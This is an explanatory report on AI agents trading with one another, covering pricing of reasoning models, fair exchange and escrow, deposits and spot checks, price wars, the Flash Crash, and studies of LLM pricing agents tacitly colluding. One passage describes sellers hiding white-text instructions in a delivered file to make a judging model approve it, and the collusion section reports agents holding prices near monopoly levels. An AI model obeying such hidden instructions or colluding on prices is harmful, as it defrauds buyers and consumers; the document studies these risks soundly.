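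Suppose an answer costs the seller 1 to produce for an honest customer and 16 for a customer who makes the model think longer. At a price *P*, the honest customer pays *P* times the cost, and the seller's cost for the other customer is 16/*P* times the price. The product of these two ratios is always 16, so reducing one increases the other. The best compromise is a price of 4, which makes both ratios 4. Ling and colleagues prove that if a model can use Θ hidden tokens for each visible one, and both kinds cost the same, no price based on the output alone can keep both ratios below √(1 + Θ). A customer can exploit the gap between price and cost by deliberately making the model think longer.

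Ling and colleagues estimate that a hostile request could cost the seller between 35 and 3,213 times as much as an ordinary one, depending on the model. The problem is smaller than those figures suggest for a service that charges by the token. The highest figure, for OpenAI's older o3 model, combines 14.3 hidden tokens per visible one with answers 210 times as long. A price per visible token would cover the extra length, leaving an unavoidable gap of √15.3, or about 3.9. A fixed price per request would cover neither the extra length nor the hidden tokens. The researchers took the hidden-token ratios from earlier publications rather than measuring them.

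Fixed prices are common, however. Ling and colleagues found up to 2,835 catalog entries with a fixed price, typically about one cent, for work of varying cost. A seller can limit its losses by capping the model's thinking. With at most three hidden tokens per visible one, the gap falls to 2. The seller can also charge for hidden tokens, but then the customer has to trust the seller's count, which a dishonest seller could inflate. For the translation, the firm avoids both problems if the translator sees the document and then quotes $30. The translator bears the risk of a difficult contract and can allow for it in the price.

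### Choosing a method

| Purchase | Suitable method | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few $0.001 lookups from an unfamiliar service | Batched x402 payments | No account needed, and even a small network fee would exceed the price |
| Thousands of lookups from a service in regular use | Batched payments or prepaid credit | Spreads the fixed fee over many requests |
| A $30 translation from a new translator | Card, with AP2 mandates if both sides support them | A chance of a refund and a record of what the firm approved |
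| A $30 translation from a translator with a good record | x402 for an exact price, if it earns a discount | Low fees, and less need for a refund |
| Shoes or other standard goods from an online shop | Agentic Commerce Protocol, or UCP with AP2 | The shop's own checkout handles stock, delivery and returns |
| AI work of unpredictable cost | A fixed quote, or a signed maximum with payment in installments | Limits the buyer's bill and the seller's unpaid work |
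| A repeat purchase while nobody is watching | AP2 mandate with a total budget and an expiry date | Others can check the limit even if the agent fails |

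## Exchanging work for money without mutual trust

The firm and the translator have agreed on $30 for a job that costs $22 to do properly. If the firm pays first, the translator can keep the money and send nothing. If the translator delivers first, the firm can read the file and not pay, and the translator can't take the file back. Agents acting for strangers may abandon a trade that both parties want, because neither side will go first.

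In computer science, *fair exchange* is the problem of ensuring that either each side gets what the other promised or neither gains anything. Torabi Dashti and Mauw, in *Fair Exchange*, give the example of a taxi passenger who tears a 100-euro note in two and hands the driver one half, keeping the other until they arrive. Half a note is worthless, so neither of them gains by cheating. However, a spiteful passenger could still keep her half, since she has given up the money either way.

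### Why two sides need a third

Two agents can't guarantee a fair swap of the file and the money just by sending each other messages. At the start neither has what it wants, and at the end both should. Messages arrive one at a time, so at some point one side, say the firm, can reconstruct the whole translation while the translator still can't collect the $30. If the firm stops there, it gets the file for nothing. Adding more messages only changes when that point comes. In 1980, Even and Yacobi published this argument, and Rabin published a similar one in 1981.

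Pagnia and Gärtner reached the same conclusion in 1999 without assuming that anyone cheats. In their model, both parties follow the rules, but either may crash, and messages may take any length of time to arrive. An agent waiting for a reply can't tell a crashed counterparty from a slow network. If it gives up, the counterparty may already have completed the trade, and if it keeps waiting, it may wait forever. As Torabi Dashti and Mauw explain, the proof shows that a fair exchange procedure would also let two computers agree on a common value under these conditions, which a 1985 result had shown to be impossible.

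If messages always arrive within a known time, deadlines can handle crashes but not cheating. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even with this timing guarantee, there is no solution without a party that everyone trusts from the start.

These results rule out certainty, but two sides can still get close to a fair exchange on their own. One method is for each to encrypt its item and reveal the key one bit at a time. If one side quits when 40 bits remain, both can search for the rest by trying up to about a trillion combinations. This takes at most about 18 minutes on a computer that tries a billion a second, but could take nearly 13 days on one that tries a million a second. In *Fairness in Electronic Commerce*, Asokan (1998) objects that individuals and large organizations don't have equal computing power, and that the method takes too many messages.

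Blockchains are consistent with the theorems because the traders still trust a third party, one made up of many computers. *Recurring Contingent Service Payment* (2022) describes how a smart contract can take over the third party's role, so that nobody has to trust a single company. But the contract is only as reliable as the blockchain, which depends on an honest majority, according to *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019).

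### Escrow

The simplest solution is for both sides to send their items to someone they trust, who checks each against its description and forwards both. A smart contract can hold the $30, but it can't judge a translation, so recent designs add an evaluator. On Virtuals, a platform for AI agents, two agents sign their terms and put the payment and the finished work in escrow. An evaluator agent decides whether the contract pays the seller or refunds the buyer. According to Mao and colleagues, ERC-8183, an Ethereum standard proposed in March 2026, turns this into a general format with a client, a provider and an evaluator. Its designers cited an unaudited figure of more than $3 million in trades between agents on Virtuals that had no escrow or verification.

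The program also needs a rule for what happens if the firm doesn't respond. If silence means a refund, the firm can use the translation and get its money back by saying nothing. In *PriME-Deal* (2026), a design for selling data, the seller reveals the decryption key and the sale settles unless the buyer challenges it within a short time. This rule would protect the translator, but a firm that can't read German would need to find someone who can before the time runs out.

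Lateness causes a similar problem. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner point out in *Fair Exchange* that only the recipient knows when a file arrived, so the firm could falsely report that a seven o'clock delivery came at ten. If the translator delivers to the escrow service instead, the service can record the time.

### Calling the third party only when something goes wrong

Most trades don't end in a dispute, so a third party that handles every file is often unnecessary. Bürk and Pfitzmann outlined a way to call on it only when needed in 1990, and Asokan, Shoup and Waidner later developed a detailed version for exchanging signatures. Asokan's thesis shows how two agents could sign a contract:

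1. The firm's agent signs the text together with the digital fingerprint of a secret number.
2. The translator's agent signs that message together with the fingerprint of its own secret number.
3. The firm's agent reveals its number.
4. The translator's agent reveals its number, which completes the contract.

If the firm's agent gets no reply to its first message, it can ask the third party to cancel. An agent that holds both signed messages but not the other side's number can ask for a replacement contract, which is just as valid. The third party acts on whichever request arrives first and gives the same answer to any later one, so one side can't get a cancellation while the other gets a contract.

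This works because the third party can supply a missing signature. For other goods, it must be able to produce the missing item or cancel the one already sent. A third party can't write the translation or, usually, reverse a stablecoin payment. The translator could send the firm an encrypted copy that only the third party can decrypt, which it would do if the translator failed to deliver. If the copy is garbage, the third party at least knows that the translator cheated.

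Pagnia and colleagues recommend that the side whose item can be canceled send it first. For example, the firm can pay by card and then dispute the charge if no file comes. Asokan calls the weakest acceptable outcome *weak fairness*, in which the victim doesn't get the item but has enough evidence to win a later dispute.

### Swapping two digital assets

If both items are tokens, programs can do all the checking. Suppose the firm holds a dollar stablecoin on blockchain A, the translator wants payment in a token on blockchain B, and a dealer will exchange one for the other. They can use *hash time-locked contracts*, programs that release tokens to whoever presents a secret number before a deadline:

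1. The firm's agent chooses a secret number and sends the dealer its fingerprint.
2. The agent locks its stablecoins on A. The dealer can collect them by presenting the number within two hours. Otherwise they go back to the firm.
3. The dealer checks this, then locks its tokens on B under the same fingerprint, with a deadline of one hour.
4. The agent presents the number on B and collects the tokens, which makes the number public.
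5. The dealer copies the number and uses it to collect the stablecoins on A.

The deadlines have to differ because, if both were two hours, the agent could collect at the last moment and leave the dealer no time to do the same. Even with different deadlines, a dealer whose software is offline during the second hour can lose both sets of tokens.

The procedure also lets one side back out at the other's expense. If prices move after the firm has locked its stablecoins, the dealer can choose not to act, and the firm has to wait two hours to get its money back. In *Failure is (literally) an Option*, Engel, Herlihy and Xue (2021) argue that the side with this choice should pay for it, and write that 2 percent is often appropriate, which would be 60 cents on $30.

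Singh, Ribeiro and Mandal (2025), in *4-Swap*, point out that the firm could also collect on B, bribe A's block producers (the computers that add blocks to it) to leave out the dealer's claim until the deadline, and then take back its own stablecoins. Their design discourages both this bribery and walking away, with four blockchain transactions, as in the basic swap. However, each side must already own some tokens on the blockchain where it wants to be paid, and the design doesn't cover bribes that the block producers themselves propose.

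### Paying for a file that a program can check

The secret number could instead be the key to an encrypted file. The translator would send the encrypted translation, and the firm would lock $30 that the translator can collect only by revealing the key. But the firm would pay for the key without knowing whether the file contains a translation.

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For some files, it can let a buyer confirm what an encrypted file contains before paying for the key. Bitcoin Core (2016) announced the first such sale on the Bitcoin network. According to Electric Coin Company's *Science Roundup*, the buyer paid 0.1 bitcoin for the solution to a 16×16 sudoku puzzle. The seller encrypted the solution and proved that the encrypted file solved the puzzle, so the buyer knew before paying that the key would reveal a correct solution.

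The same idea works for a file whose fingerprint the buyer already knows, such as a published dataset. *Plaintext-Scale Fair Data Exchange* (2025) builds on a method that needs only three messages on the blockchain: the seller's commitment to the file, the payment and the key. Other designs, including FairSwap, leave out the advance proof and use a smart contract to resolve complaints afterward.

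No automated test can establish that a translation is good. A program can confirm that the file has twelve pages, contains every clause number and uses each defined term consistently. Those checks are worth running before payment, but a bad translation can pass them all. Pagnia and colleagues give the example of a buyer who wants a text containing certain keywords. A seller who knows the list can meet that requirement by stringing the words together into nonsense.

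If the firm wrote the checking program, it could also cheat by making the program send back a copy of the translation and then report that the file had failed. The escrow service should use a standard program that both sides have approved, or run the firm's program without network access.

### Paying in parts

The firm could also pay $2.50 for each of the twelve pages as it arrives. It can stop if the first page is bad, and if it stops paying, it gets at most one free page. The Machine Payments Protocol supports this kind of trade. According to Mao and colleagues, the buyer signs a voucher for each part, and the voucher draws on money already in escrow.

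Paying for each piece as it arrives suits a series of exchange-rate lookups, each useful on its own, much better than it suits the translation of a twelve-page contract. At $2.50 a page, a firm that has received eleven pages has paid $27.50 for something it may be unable to use. The translator could then demand $20 for the last page, and the firm might pay if it had a deadline in the morning. Holding back most of the price until the last page would prevent this, but the translator would again risk working for nothing.

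### Deposits and spot checks

For the translation, the firm needs escrow, someone who can judge German, and a way to avoid paying that person to check every job. With a deposit, occasional checks can be enough.

Suppose the translator puts up a deposit of *D* dollars, and someone checks a randomly chosen share *q* of jobs after delivery. Honest work earns $30 − $22 = $8. A poor imitation costs $2 to produce, so it earns $28 if it gets through. A translator who is caught loses the payment and the deposit, so the average gain from cheating is:

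28 − *q* × (30 + *D*)

Honesty pays better when this is less than $8, which means:

*D* > 20/*q* − 30

The last column below assumes that a German-speaking lawyer charges $60 for each check.

| Share of jobs checked | Deposit must exceed | Average cost of checks per job |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $370 | $3 |
| 10% | $170 | $6 |
| 25% | $50 | $15 |
| 50% | $10 | $30 |

The firm gains only $10 from a $30 translation, so at the lawyer's rate it can't afford to check more than one job in six. Large deposits with few checks are therefore the better choice. Locking up $170 for a day costs the translator about 5 cents at a 10 percent annual cost of capital. But a translator with 100 jobs in progress would need $17,000 for deposits, which could keep out honest newcomers.

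The calculation is less favorable when checks make mistakes. Suppose a check catches 80 percent of imitations and wrongly fails 5 percent of good translations. At a checking rate of 10 percent, the deposit must exceed $237 to deter cheating, and wrong verdicts cost an honest translator an average of $1.33 per job. If the check wrongly fails 25 percent of good translations, no deposit works, because any deposit large enough to deter cheating would cost an honest translator more than $9 per job on average, which is more than the $8 it earns.

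The translator must also believe that the firm will really check. Once the file has arrived, the firm would rather save the $60 a check costs, and a translator who expects this can cheat. To make the threat believable, the firm can pay the average cost of $6 per job into a pool that funds checks across many jobs, with a random draw that neither side controls choosing which jobs the lawyer checks.

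Requiring deposits from both sides can remove the need for a judge, but it also makes extortion possible. *FileBounty* (2020) describes a Bitcoin scheme called NashX in which each side deposits more than the trade is worth, and a failed trade may destroy both deposits. A firm that has received its translation could withhold confirmation unless the translator returns $15, and the translator would lose more by refusing.

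### Checking machine-learning work

If the translator is a language model, the firm may want to check whether the service ran the model it advertised and whether the translation is right. Most technical methods check only which model ran.

| Method | What a pass establishes | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the job | The same model gives a matching result | About one more run for each job checked | The checker needs the same model and settings, and tiny numerical differences can change the wording |
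| Secure hardware | A particular program ran on a protected chip, which signs a statement of what it loaded | Usually small, if the seller has such a chip | The buyer relies on the chip's maker, and on the operator being unable to extract its key |
| Cryptographic proof | The output came from a model that the seller committed to beforehand | Far more computing than the run itself | Cost, especially for large models |
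| Judging model | Another model found the translation acceptable | Often about as much as another run | The judge can be wrong, or a seller can fool it |

Suppose the translation takes $1 of computing. Repeating one job in ten adds 10 cents to the average cost per job. A cryptographic proof that took 100 times as much computing as the translation would cost $100, far more than the trade's $18 surplus. Proofs make more sense for small models, or where one wrong result could trigger a large payment.

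None of the first three methods would detect an honest mistake. Mittal describes an agent that summarizes indemnification clauses in fluent prose but loses track of which party indemnifies which. A proof that the advertised model wrote that summary would still be valid. A firm with a good German lawyer to check the work may not care which model did it.

A judging model can at least look for such mistakes. Human reviewers mostly agreed with the judging model in BazaarBench, but that model assessed messages between traders, which may be easier to judge than legal German. Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if they always err together. Mittal warns that models with similar training data tend to fail on the same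 inputs, so the firm should choose judges from different developers and test them on translations with known errors.

### Who decides, and who might bribe them

The two sides should name the judge before the work starts. Otherwise each side will want a judge that favors it, and a translator might suggest one that it secretly runs. The two sides also have to agree on what the judge may see, since showing it a confidential contract would expose the contract to one more stranger.

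A larger deposit gives a cheating translator more reason to bribe the judge. If a translator would lose a $170 deposit and a $30 payment when caught, it would pay the judge almost $200 for a favorable ruling. To deter bribery, the judge can also put up a deposit. If auditors re-examine one ruling in five and detect every bribed ruling they check, the judge's deposit must exceed $1,000 to make a $200 bribe unprofitable. Mittal proposes similar deposits for parties that certify agents' abilities, but concedes that a seller and a certifier can still profit by colluding until buyers notice.

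The firm may also have a reason to cheat. If it receives the forfeited deposit, a false complaint could bring it $200 and a free translation. Destroying the deposit instead would limit its gain to the $30 refund, but a firm with a real complaint would then get nothing for any loss beyond that refund.

Sellers can try to fool a judging model without paying anyone, for example by hiding instructions to approve the work in white text on a white page of the delivered file. Mao and colleagues identify the evaluator as a new point of attack because whoever controls its decision controls the money in escrow. The escrow service can remove hidden text and accept only a verdict in a fixed format, but instructions in visible text could still fool the model.

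Traders may not ask for a ruling on a dispute if it costs too much. *Formalizing Cost Fairness for Two-Party Exchange Protocols using Game Theory* (2022) notes that earlier work on fair exchange ignored the cost of involving the third party. Suppose an honest translator has a 90 percent chance of recovering $30 from a human arbitrator who charges $60. If the translator must pay the fee whatever the outcome, it loses $33 on average and should give up. If the loser pays, it gains $21 on average and should go ahead. Each side would have to put $60 in escrow at the start, since a loser with an anonymous account could otherwise disappear without paying. A judging model could rule first for a small fee, and either side could then appeal to the arbitrator if it were willing to risk the $60.

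## Price wars, crashes and congestion

An agent with sound limits and honest counterparties can still lose money because of how other agents react to it. Cutting a price, placing a large order or making a popular choice may be sensible for one agent but harmful when many do the same.

### A price war between two translators

Suppose two translators each spend $20 on each job and compete for 100 customers a day, none of whom will pay more than $40. Eighty customers take the cheaper offer. The other 20 don't compare prices and split evenly, so the cheaper translator gets 90 jobs and the more expensive one gets 10. If their prices are equal, each gets 50. The translators take turns changing their prices, in whole dollars. The table shows what a translator can earn in a day.

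| Rival's price | By undercutting it by $1 | By matching it | By charging $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $1,710 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $30 | $810 | $500 | $200 |
| $24 | $270 | $200 | $200 |
| $23 | $180 | $150 | $200 |

Undercutting pays best until the rival's price reaches $23, so the price falls a dollar at a time from $40 to $23. The next translator to move then goes back to $40, because it would earn more from the ten customers who don't compare prices than from another cut. Its rival moves from $23 to $39, and the undercutting starts again.

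If each price lasts a day, each translator earns an average of about $537 a day over the cycle. Each would earn $1,000 if both stayed at $40, but neither can ensure that alone, and a translator that stays at $40 while its rival undercuts it earns only $200. Customers benefit from the cycle, paying about $31 on average instead of $40.

### IBM's pricing programs

*Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) describes the same cycle in IBM's simulations of five sellers offering identical books. A quarter of the buyers checked one price, a quarter checked two and half checked all five. The simplest pricing program kept moving its price in one direction until profit fell, then reversed. Another calculated the price that would earn the most until a rival next changed its price, which usually meant undercutting. A third drew its prices at random from a range derived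 from game theory for sellers who can't see their rivals' prices before setting their own.

| Sellers in the market | Profit per seller, as a share of what a cartel would earn |
|---|---|
| Five random pricers | 26% |
| Five undercutters | 67% |
| Five simple programs | 77% |
| One undercutter and four simple programs | 138% for the undercutter, 45% for each of the others |

Sellers do best when they all use the simple program, even though it works with the least information. But the first seller to switch to undercutting raises its profit by 78 percent, and the others then have the same reason to switch. Once all five have switched, each earns less than it did at the start.

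Among sellers that undercut their rivals, the one that repriced fastest earned the most. Kephart and colleagues predicted an arms race in which booksellers would send a price-comparison site over a billion requests a day without buying anything. They suggested that the site charge a small fee per request.

The researchers trained a pricing program to consider later profits as well as immediate ones. Against a single undercutter, it learned to end the price war early by cutting its price so sharply that the rival raised its own price back to the top instead of undercutting again. Both sellers earned over 20 percent more than two undercutters would have. When two of the trained programs learned against each other, their prices stayed close to the monopoly price, so buyers lost the benefit of competition.

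Price wars can also hurt buyers. In another IBM simulation, sellers chose which kinds of articles to carry as well as what to charge. They crowded into the most profitable kinds, sometimes leaving no seller for readers with other interests. In *Pricing information bundles in a dynamic environment*, Kephart and Brooks report that most of the pricing programs they tested fell into price wars when buyers were sensitive to price, but all of them settled on a stable price when buyers were sensitive to quality.

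### Agent Bazaar's crash

Language models may keep cutting prices until they go bankrupt, unlike IBM's undercutting agents, which eventually stopped. Karten and colleagues found this in another part of Agent Bazaar, the project with the simulated used-car market. Five firms, all run by the same model, sold an identical product for 365 simulated days. Each firm began with $500, paid $1 per item and $2 a day in overhead, and chose its price and how much stock to buy. Buyers looked at one, three or five firms and took the lowest price. The next table shows the results when buyers looked at three.

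| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Average price at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

With three runs per model, 87 percent is 13 of 15 firms. Buyers paid low prices during the war, but more than three times the unit cost once most competitors had gone.

Showing buyers more prices made the market less stable. When buyers saw only one firm, instructing three of the five firms to hold their prices above cost kept bankruptcies at or below 20 percent. When buyers saw three firms, the same measure left bankruptcy rates above 80 percent with Gemini and GPT, and Gemini's rate fell to 7 percent only when all five firms followed the instructions. When buyers compared all five firms, more than 65 percent of firms failed with every model, even if all five had the instructions.

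A firm can price above cost and still fail. If every buyer sees every price, the cheapest firm can take nearly all the sales, while the rest still pay for overhead and unsold stock. The simulation by Karten and colleagues seems harsh, because its profit formula takes 5 percent of a firm's cash every day, which makes it hard to build a reserve. They expect the complexity of real markets to make such failures worse. But their firms sold identical goods, and sellers whose goods differ have less reason to match every price cut.

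The researchers then trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, by rewarding it for good market outcomes. During training, firm survival rose from 21 to 87 percent. Survival among untrained firms in the same markets also rose, from zero to 68 percent. Prices settled near $2, twice the unit cost. But these markets lasted only 32 days, and the untrained firms all ran on a fixed copy of the original model. Nobody has shown that the trained model would keep a market stable against rivals that also learn.

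### The $23 million book

Two simple pricing rules can also push prices up without limit. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, for well over $1 million each. Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that a seller called profnath set its price each day at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

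Each daily round of changes multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, an increase of nearly 27 percent. At that rate, a $135 book would pass $23 million in 51 days. The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day, profnath reset its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed to $134.97.

Profnath evidently wanted to slightly undercut its rival. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own a copy and planned to buy profnath's if a customer ordered one, which would explain the markup. Each rule made sense if the other seller's price stayed fixed. Together they would raise prices forever, because the product of the two multipliers was above 1. If it had been below 1, prices would have fallen toward zero. A ceiling of $500 in either program would have stopped the rise.

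### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, US share indexes fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission investigated this *Flash Crash*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their report.

Traders were already nervous that afternoon. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using people and programs that took price and time into account.

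High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought some of the first contracts and then passed them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Volume rose although few buyers were keeping the contracts, and the selling program sold faster in response. The danger is similar to that of the booksellers' rules. If every contract the program sold changed hands 12 times within a minute, then under the 9 percent rule it would sell 12 × 0.09 = 1.08 contracts in the next minute for each one it had just sold, and selling would keep growing.

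At 2:45:28 the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilized when trading resumed, and soon began to recover.

A second crisis began in individual shares at about the same time. Many trading firms had programs that paused automatically after a sharp price move so that someone could check what was wrong. The pauses protected each firm, but when many firms withdrew together, some shares had hardly any buyers left. A few trades went through at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60 percent away from earlier prices.

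Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the exchange's trade records in *The Flash Crash* (2010) and concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by selling ahead of slower traders as buyers disappeared. The mutual fund's program may not have been the only cause. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader with fraud and market manipulation, including the use of programs that place deceptive orders (Encyclopedia.pub).

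Tomašev and colleagues warn that a similar crash among AI agents could spread to the wider economy. They suggest partly separating the agents' market, for example by giving it its own currency, but acknowledge that a completely sealed market would be useless.

### Too many messages

The firm's agent can ask a hundred translators for quotes almost as cheaply as it can ask three. In the earlier search example, prices were spread evenly from $20 to $40. If each inquiry costs the agent only a tenth of a cent, then under the stopping rule it keeps asking until it finds a price of $20.20 or less, which takes 100 inquiries on average. If each translator spends 5 cents of computing to read the request and quote, the translators together spend $5 on every job, and eventually have to recover it through higher prices.

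The table shows the effect of making the agent pay each translator 5 cents for a quote.

| Fee per quote | Average number of inquiries | Firm's surplus before inquiry costs | Cost of asking and quoting | Surplus left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $19.90 | $5.10 | $14.80 |
| 5 cents | 14 | $19.29 | $0.71 | $18.57 |

The fee makes the agent stop sooner because it pays the full cost of its questions. The agent gets a slightly worse price on average, but the savings are much larger. The fee should stay close to the cost of quoting, or some services will answer requests just to collect it. It also matters who sets the fee. Kephart and colleagues calculated that a comparison service with a monopoly on price information could charge enough to take nearly all the surplus in the market.

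### Everyone chooses the same seller

Agents can overload a seller even if each sends only one request. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated 50 shippers that chose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. The shippers ran on small models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Each shipper ranked three companies, and its load went to the first with room left. In one set of companies, GPT agents sent 34 to 38 of their 50 requests on the first day to the same company, which was reliable and cheap. The Claude and Gemini agents also chose that company most often.

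The market partly corrected this. In that set of carriers, the favorite's price reached the simulation's ceiling within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74 percent to about 12 percent. Shippers turned to cheap newcomers, which then earned ratings. But across the five runs, the average price paid rose by about 80 percent and the shippers' surplus halved.

Ezaki and colleagues found that telling shippers how much room each carrier had left worked much better. The share of first choices going to the three most popular carriers fell from 46 to 29 percent by the end of the month, and the shippers' average surplus roughly doubled. Mixing the three companies' models lowered the share only to 41 percent. That drop could be chance, since the researchers ran the mixed market five times. A translator could also publish how many jobs it can still take tonight, though it might understate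 the number to make buyers hurry.

Language models are also worse than people at deliberately giving different answers. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models to name something, such as a city or a letter, and rewarded them for giving a different answer from their partner. Two people gave the same answer 3.5 percent of the time, while two copies of the same model did so 27 percent of the time. Pairing different models or making their output more random reduced the matches, but people still matched less often.

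An ordinary random-number generator can solve that problem. If 20 translators are equally acceptable and each agent draws one at random, any two agents pick the same translator only 5 percent of the time. The firm could have its agent draw among all quotes within $1 of the best and pay at most $1 more than the best price.

Shared mistakes are harder to fix. If the errors of *N* forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about this many independent forecasters:

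*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between agents on the same model, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. Ten such agents trading forecasts were right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than one agent alone, which was right 70.2 percent of the time. Between different models the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.5 for one model and 2.5 for different ones. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about financial markets, where shared model behavior creates a risk that adding agents does not remove.

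An update to a popular model can also suddenly change what agents buy. In the mock store that Allouah and colleagues built, an update to Gemini shifted a large share of sales from some products to others, although the products had not changed. After such an update, a translation agent might suddenly lose its customers or get far more than it can serve.

### Slowing agents down

Message fees and published capacity help with congestion but don't stop price wars or crashes. One remedy for the race to reprice is *batch trading*, in which an exchange collects orders for a fixed period and then settles them all together, so an agent gains nothing by answering a twentieth of a second sooner. Kephart and colleagues thought that ever-faster repricing would naturally lead sellers to bid in an auction whenever a buyer appeared. The drawbacks are delay and the need for someone to run the auction.

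Random delays are simpler. If a marketplace holds each message for a random time of up to ten seconds, an agent with a lead of a twentieth of a second over a rival arrives first only 50.5 percent of the time. But an agent that sends the same offer under ten false identities gets ten chances at a short delay, and beats a single rival about 91 percent of the time. The marketplace would also need to check identities or charge for messages.

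Trading halts give people time to find out what is happening, though they also stop anyone who urgently needs to trade. Evidence from the 2010 flash crash favors one halt for the whole market over separate pauses by each trader. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short halts followed by an auction to restart trading. They prefer this to taxes or fees on fast trading, because fast traders would pass those costs on to everyone else. After the crash, US regulators introduced a five-minute pause for shares that moved 10 percent within five minutes. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the new rules still failed to protect investors in another flash crash in August 2015. A halt is harder to impose on an open network, because a smart contract can stop trading on its own exchange but agents can keep trading elsewhere.

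Each agent should still have its own price floor and ceiling. A ceiling would have kept the book's price from reaching $23 million, and a floor that covers overhead can keep a seller out of a ruinous price war. But if thousands of agents have the same limits, they may all withdraw at once, as the trading firms did in 2010. Setting the limits at different levels would spread out the withdrawals, and an agent that reaches its limit could trade smaller amounts before it stops.

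Using a variety of models reduces shared errors, but it doesn't help when every model correctly identifies the same seller as the best. It also requires some users to accept a weaker agent for the good of the market. Few would volunteer, since weaker agents got worse prices in Anthropic's office market.

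## Collusion between pricing agents

In the price war between two translators, each would have earned $1,000 a day if both had kept charging $40. They can keep charging that price without communicating if each expects the other to punish a price cut. Economists call this *tacit collusion*. Unlike a bidding ring, it needs no agreement, which makes it hard to prove and usually lawful.

### When the fear of a price war is enough

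Suppose now that all 100 customers compare prices. Two translators with costs of $20 who both charge $40 earn $1,000 a day each. A translator that charges a cent less takes every customer and earns almost $2,000 that day. If its rival responds by dropping its price to $20 for good, neither earns anything afterward. Let δ be the discount factor, here the value today of a dollar that arrives tomorrow. Keeping the price at $40 is worth

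1,000 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − δ)

which is at least $2,000 if δ is at least 0.5. With *n* identical sellers, each earns 1/*n* of the total profit by keeping the price high, and could take all of it for one day by cutting. Keeping it high pays if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

so five sellers need a factor of 0.8.

That condition is easy to meet when prices change daily. At 10 percent annual interest, a dollar tomorrow is worth about 99.97 cents today, which satisfies the formula for more than 3,000 sellers. Nobody expects 3,000 translators to keep a common price, so impatience can't be the main obstacle. The formula assumes that every seller sees a price cut at once and that all of them have already settled on $40. It doesn't predict that they will settle there. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the same theory allows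 prices near cost as well as prices near the monopoly level. Only experiments can show which prices a particular kind of agent reaches.

### From learning programs to language models

*Institutional AI* (2026) traces research on collusion between pricing agents to work on automated repricing in 1999, and by 2000 IBM's trained pricing programs were keeping prices near the monopoly level. The best-known result came in 2020, when the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published experiments with *Q-learning*. A Q-learning program keeps a score for each price it could charge, given the prices both sellers charged last time. It usually picks the highest-scoring price, sometimes tries another at random, and adjusts the chosen price's score according to the profit that follows. Pairs of these programs learned to charge high prices without communicating.

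Such training takes a long time. In a later experiment, researchers stopped training only after the programs' preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 periods, or more than 11 years for a shop that changes its price every hour.

Language models can keep prices high without that training. In 2024 Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported that GPT-4 agents did so. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes their experiment. Two agents sold similar products that cost them $1 each. Every period, each agent saw prices from up to 100 earlier periods, along with its own sales, profits and notes, and then set a new price. The agents couldn't exchange messages and didn't know how demand depended on price.

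The *competitive price* in this market was $1.47. At that price, neither seller could gain by changing its own price once while the other's stayed the same. The competitive price was above cost because some customers would stay with a slightly more expensive seller. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about $1.92.

Fish and colleagues tested two prompts in 21 runs each. Both told the agent to maximize long-run profit. One added a warning against actions that "undermine profitability," and the other a reminder that lower prices usually bring more sales. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, but prices ended above the competitive level with both, and close to the monopoly price with the first.

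The agents often wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid price wars. To test whether these notes affected prices, the researchers returned to saved moments in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with worries about a price war, and had it set its price again. The agent then charged more than it had originally.

### More sellers and different agents

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the same market to test how easily such collusion breaks down. The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1 32B, a small open model, and the prompt gave them a discount factor of 0.95. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods. In a market with two of these patient agents, prices settled at $1.80, 22 percent above the competitive price.

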